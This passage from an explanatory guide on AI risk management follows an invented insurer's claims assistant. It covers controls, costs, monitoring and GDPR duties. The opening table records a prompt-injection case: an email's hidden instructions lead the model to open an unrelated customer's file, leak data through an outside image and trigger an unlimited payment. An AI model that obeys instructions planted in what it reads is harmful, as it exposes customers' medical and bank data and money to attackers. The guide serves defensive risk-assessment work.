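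| Cause | The model followed instructions in the email. The search tool let it open an unrelated customer's file, the draft window loaded an image from an outside address, and the payment function had no limit for each claim. |
| Consequence | Anyone who knows the claims address could obtain customers' medical and bank details. A dishonest policyholder could also obtain at least €10,000 with one email. |
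| Repair | Application team: block links and images from outside addresses in drafts. Payments team: require a handler's approval for every payment. Search team, by the end of January: open only files linked to the claim. |
| Retest | Put an image from the tester's server into a draft by hand and check that the server receives no request. Call the payment function without an approval and check that it refuses. Then repeat all 200 email runs. Close the finding if no data leaves and no payment goes through, even if the model still follows the email. |

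The entry for the cause matters most in choosing the repair. If the engineer had written only that the model was vulnerable to prompt injection, the developers might have added a warning to the system prompt and left all three permissions unchanged. The retest also checks the two main repairs directly, so they cannot pass just because the model happened to resist the email.

### What the controls change

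Blocking outside links and requiring approval for payments are design limits, so they leave the attack success rate at 2%.

The loss from each successful attack falls to €2,000. About €1,000 of this is staff time to investigate. The rest is the average loss from a handler overlooking another customer's details in a draft and sending it to the attacker. The engineer puts the chance of that at one in thirty and the cost at €30,000.

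| Invented figure | Before the controls | After the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile emails a year | 50 | 50 |
| Attack success rate | 2% | 2% |
| Expected successes a year | 1 | 1 |
| Loss per success | €40,000 | €2,000 |
| Expected loss a year | €40,000 | €2,000 |
| Loss in a bad year, with 20 successes | €800,000 | €40,000 |

The approvals cost Alderhof €4,000 a year, since it makes 6,000 small payments a year and checking each one takes a minute at €40 an hour. This is far less than the €38,000 by which the controls reduce the expected loss. Switching to a model that attackers could fool only half as often would save €20,000 a year without the controls, but just €1,000 with them.

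The one-in-thirty chance is a guess about how people behave, which the engineer can test. OWASP recommends checking whether urgent wording or approval fatigue gets bad requests past the staff who review them. The engineer could mix invented drafts containing the wrong customer's details into the handlers' real work, block those drafts from reaching anyone, and count how many the handlers try to send. Each success would cost €4,000 if handlers missed one in ten, which Alderhof could still accept, but €11,000 if they missed one in three, which would exceed the director's limit.

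Accidents may cost more than attacks. Suppose 800 emails a year come from customers who share a name with another customer. In the test, 1% of drafts replying to such emails contained the wrong details, which would mean eight a year. If handlers overlook one in thirty of those, and each leak costs €30,000, the expected loss is €8,000 a year. Alderhof therefore adds ordinary code that compares the names and policy numbers in each draft with those on the claim, and holds the draft if they differ. This should also catch some drafts that an attacker has influenced, but the €2,000 does not include that benefit.

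ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to compare its controls with the standard's reference list and to justify each control it includes or leaves out. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, which links 51 AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, can save some of this work if auditors, customers and regulators each use a different framework.

### A feature the company refuses

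Alderhof's product manager wants the assistant to update a customer's bank details when the customer asks by email. Staff handle 1,200 such requests a year at five minutes each, so automating them would save 100 hours, or €4,000.

The engineer recommends refusing this feature. The payment function is safer because it pays only into the account already in the file, and the feature would let an email change that account. The approval step would offer little protection if a stranger redirected a customer's payout, because the handler would see a genuine customer, a valid claim and an account that matches the file.

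Claims that staff pay by hand average €6,000, so one redirected payout a year would cost more than the feature saves, even before counting the harm to the customer. Ordinary code could not fix the design either, because nothing in an email proves that a new account number belongs to the customer.

The claims director refuses the feature and approves an alternative. Customers will change their account details themselves, after logging in with a second proof of identity, and the assistant may only draft a reply that tells them where to do so. The record includes the reason for the refusal, so a new product manager who proposes the same feature next year will have to address that reason.

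Refusal is one of four traditional ways to treat a risk, along with reducing it, accepting it and transferring it, for instance to an insurer. The Cloud Security Alliance describes how the company StackAware used all four under ISO/IEC 42001. StackAware accepted the risk that OpenAI might leak data between OpenAI's customers, citing its own lack of leverage. A small customer may have no better choice for a service it needs, but Alderhof can easily do without this feature.

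### Who accepts the remaining risk

With both controls in place, the expected loss of €2,000 and the bad-year loss of €40,000 are within the claims director's limits. ISO/IEC 42001 requires designated managers to approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk. The data protection officer gives written advice first, because medical notes could still leak through a draft that a handler sends by mistake. The director can accept the cost to Alderhof, but customers keep their rights under the GDPR.

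A signature means little unless it is clear what the signer knew. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company proposed what such a decision should record for important AI systems. Alderhof's invented record covers the same points:

- The approval covers one named model version, the current system prompt and the assistant's three tools.
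- The evidence is the November test of 200 runs and the retest of both repairs.
- The main limitations are that all four successes came from one email, that 50 hostile emails a year is an assumption, and that nobody has tested repair firms' reports.
- The assistant may not read those reports, and the search team must finish its repair by the end of January.
- The claims director accepts the residual risk for six months. A new model, tool or source of data ends the approval early.

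The risk also goes into the company-wide risk register. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, explains how such registers let senior managers weigh technology risks alongside the company's other risks. This company-wide view matters when several systems share a weakness. If Alderhof ran five assistants on the same model, each with a bad-year loss of €40,000, one effective email might work against all five in the same year. The combined loss of €200,000 would be twice what any director may accept, even though each assistant had passed its own review.

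### Monitoring and retesting

The engineer can work out from the accepted figures when the approval no longer holds. The expected loss reaches the director's limit of €10,000 when

hostile emails a year × 2% × €2,000 = €10,000

which gives 250 emails a year. If the true success rate is 5%, the limit is 100. Alderhof uses the lower number and reopens the assessment if it finds more than eight hostile emails in a month. This counts only the emails it detects, so the engineer also looks for effects that don't depend on recognising hostile text. Examples are a search for a file unrelated to the claim, a blocked request to an outside server, or an unusual number of payments that handlers refuse.

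Once a week, a short program repeats the harmless checks from the sample finding, such as placing an outside image in a draft. The full set of 200 runs takes longer, so the engineer repeats it every six months and whenever the model, the system prompt or a tool changes. OWASP advises reviewing the choice of attacks each time. ISO/IEC 42001 has clauses on internal audits, management reviews and repeating the risk assessment. NIST has matched the clause on repeating the risk assessment to the periodic reviews in its AI Risk Management Framework.

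A company can easily remove controls too soon after a good retest. If a new model withstood all 200 attack runs, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. A drop from four successful attacks to one would be even weaker evidence of improvement, because it could easily be chance. Neither result would justify letting the assistant approve payments by itself again.

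Monitoring also has a legal purpose. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, Alderhof must report a personal data breach to the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If Alderhof confirms on a Friday at 4 p.m. that the assistant has sent out a customer's medical notes, it has until Monday at 4 p.m. It can send the first facts by then and add the rest later. Under Article 34, it must also tell the affected customers without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

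The GDPR requires a processor to tell Alderhof about a breach without undue delay but sets no deadline in hours. Alderhof's contract with the model provider therefore sets a 24-hour limit and gives a telephone number that someone answers at weekends. Whoever answers it can switch the assistant off without first reaching the claims director.
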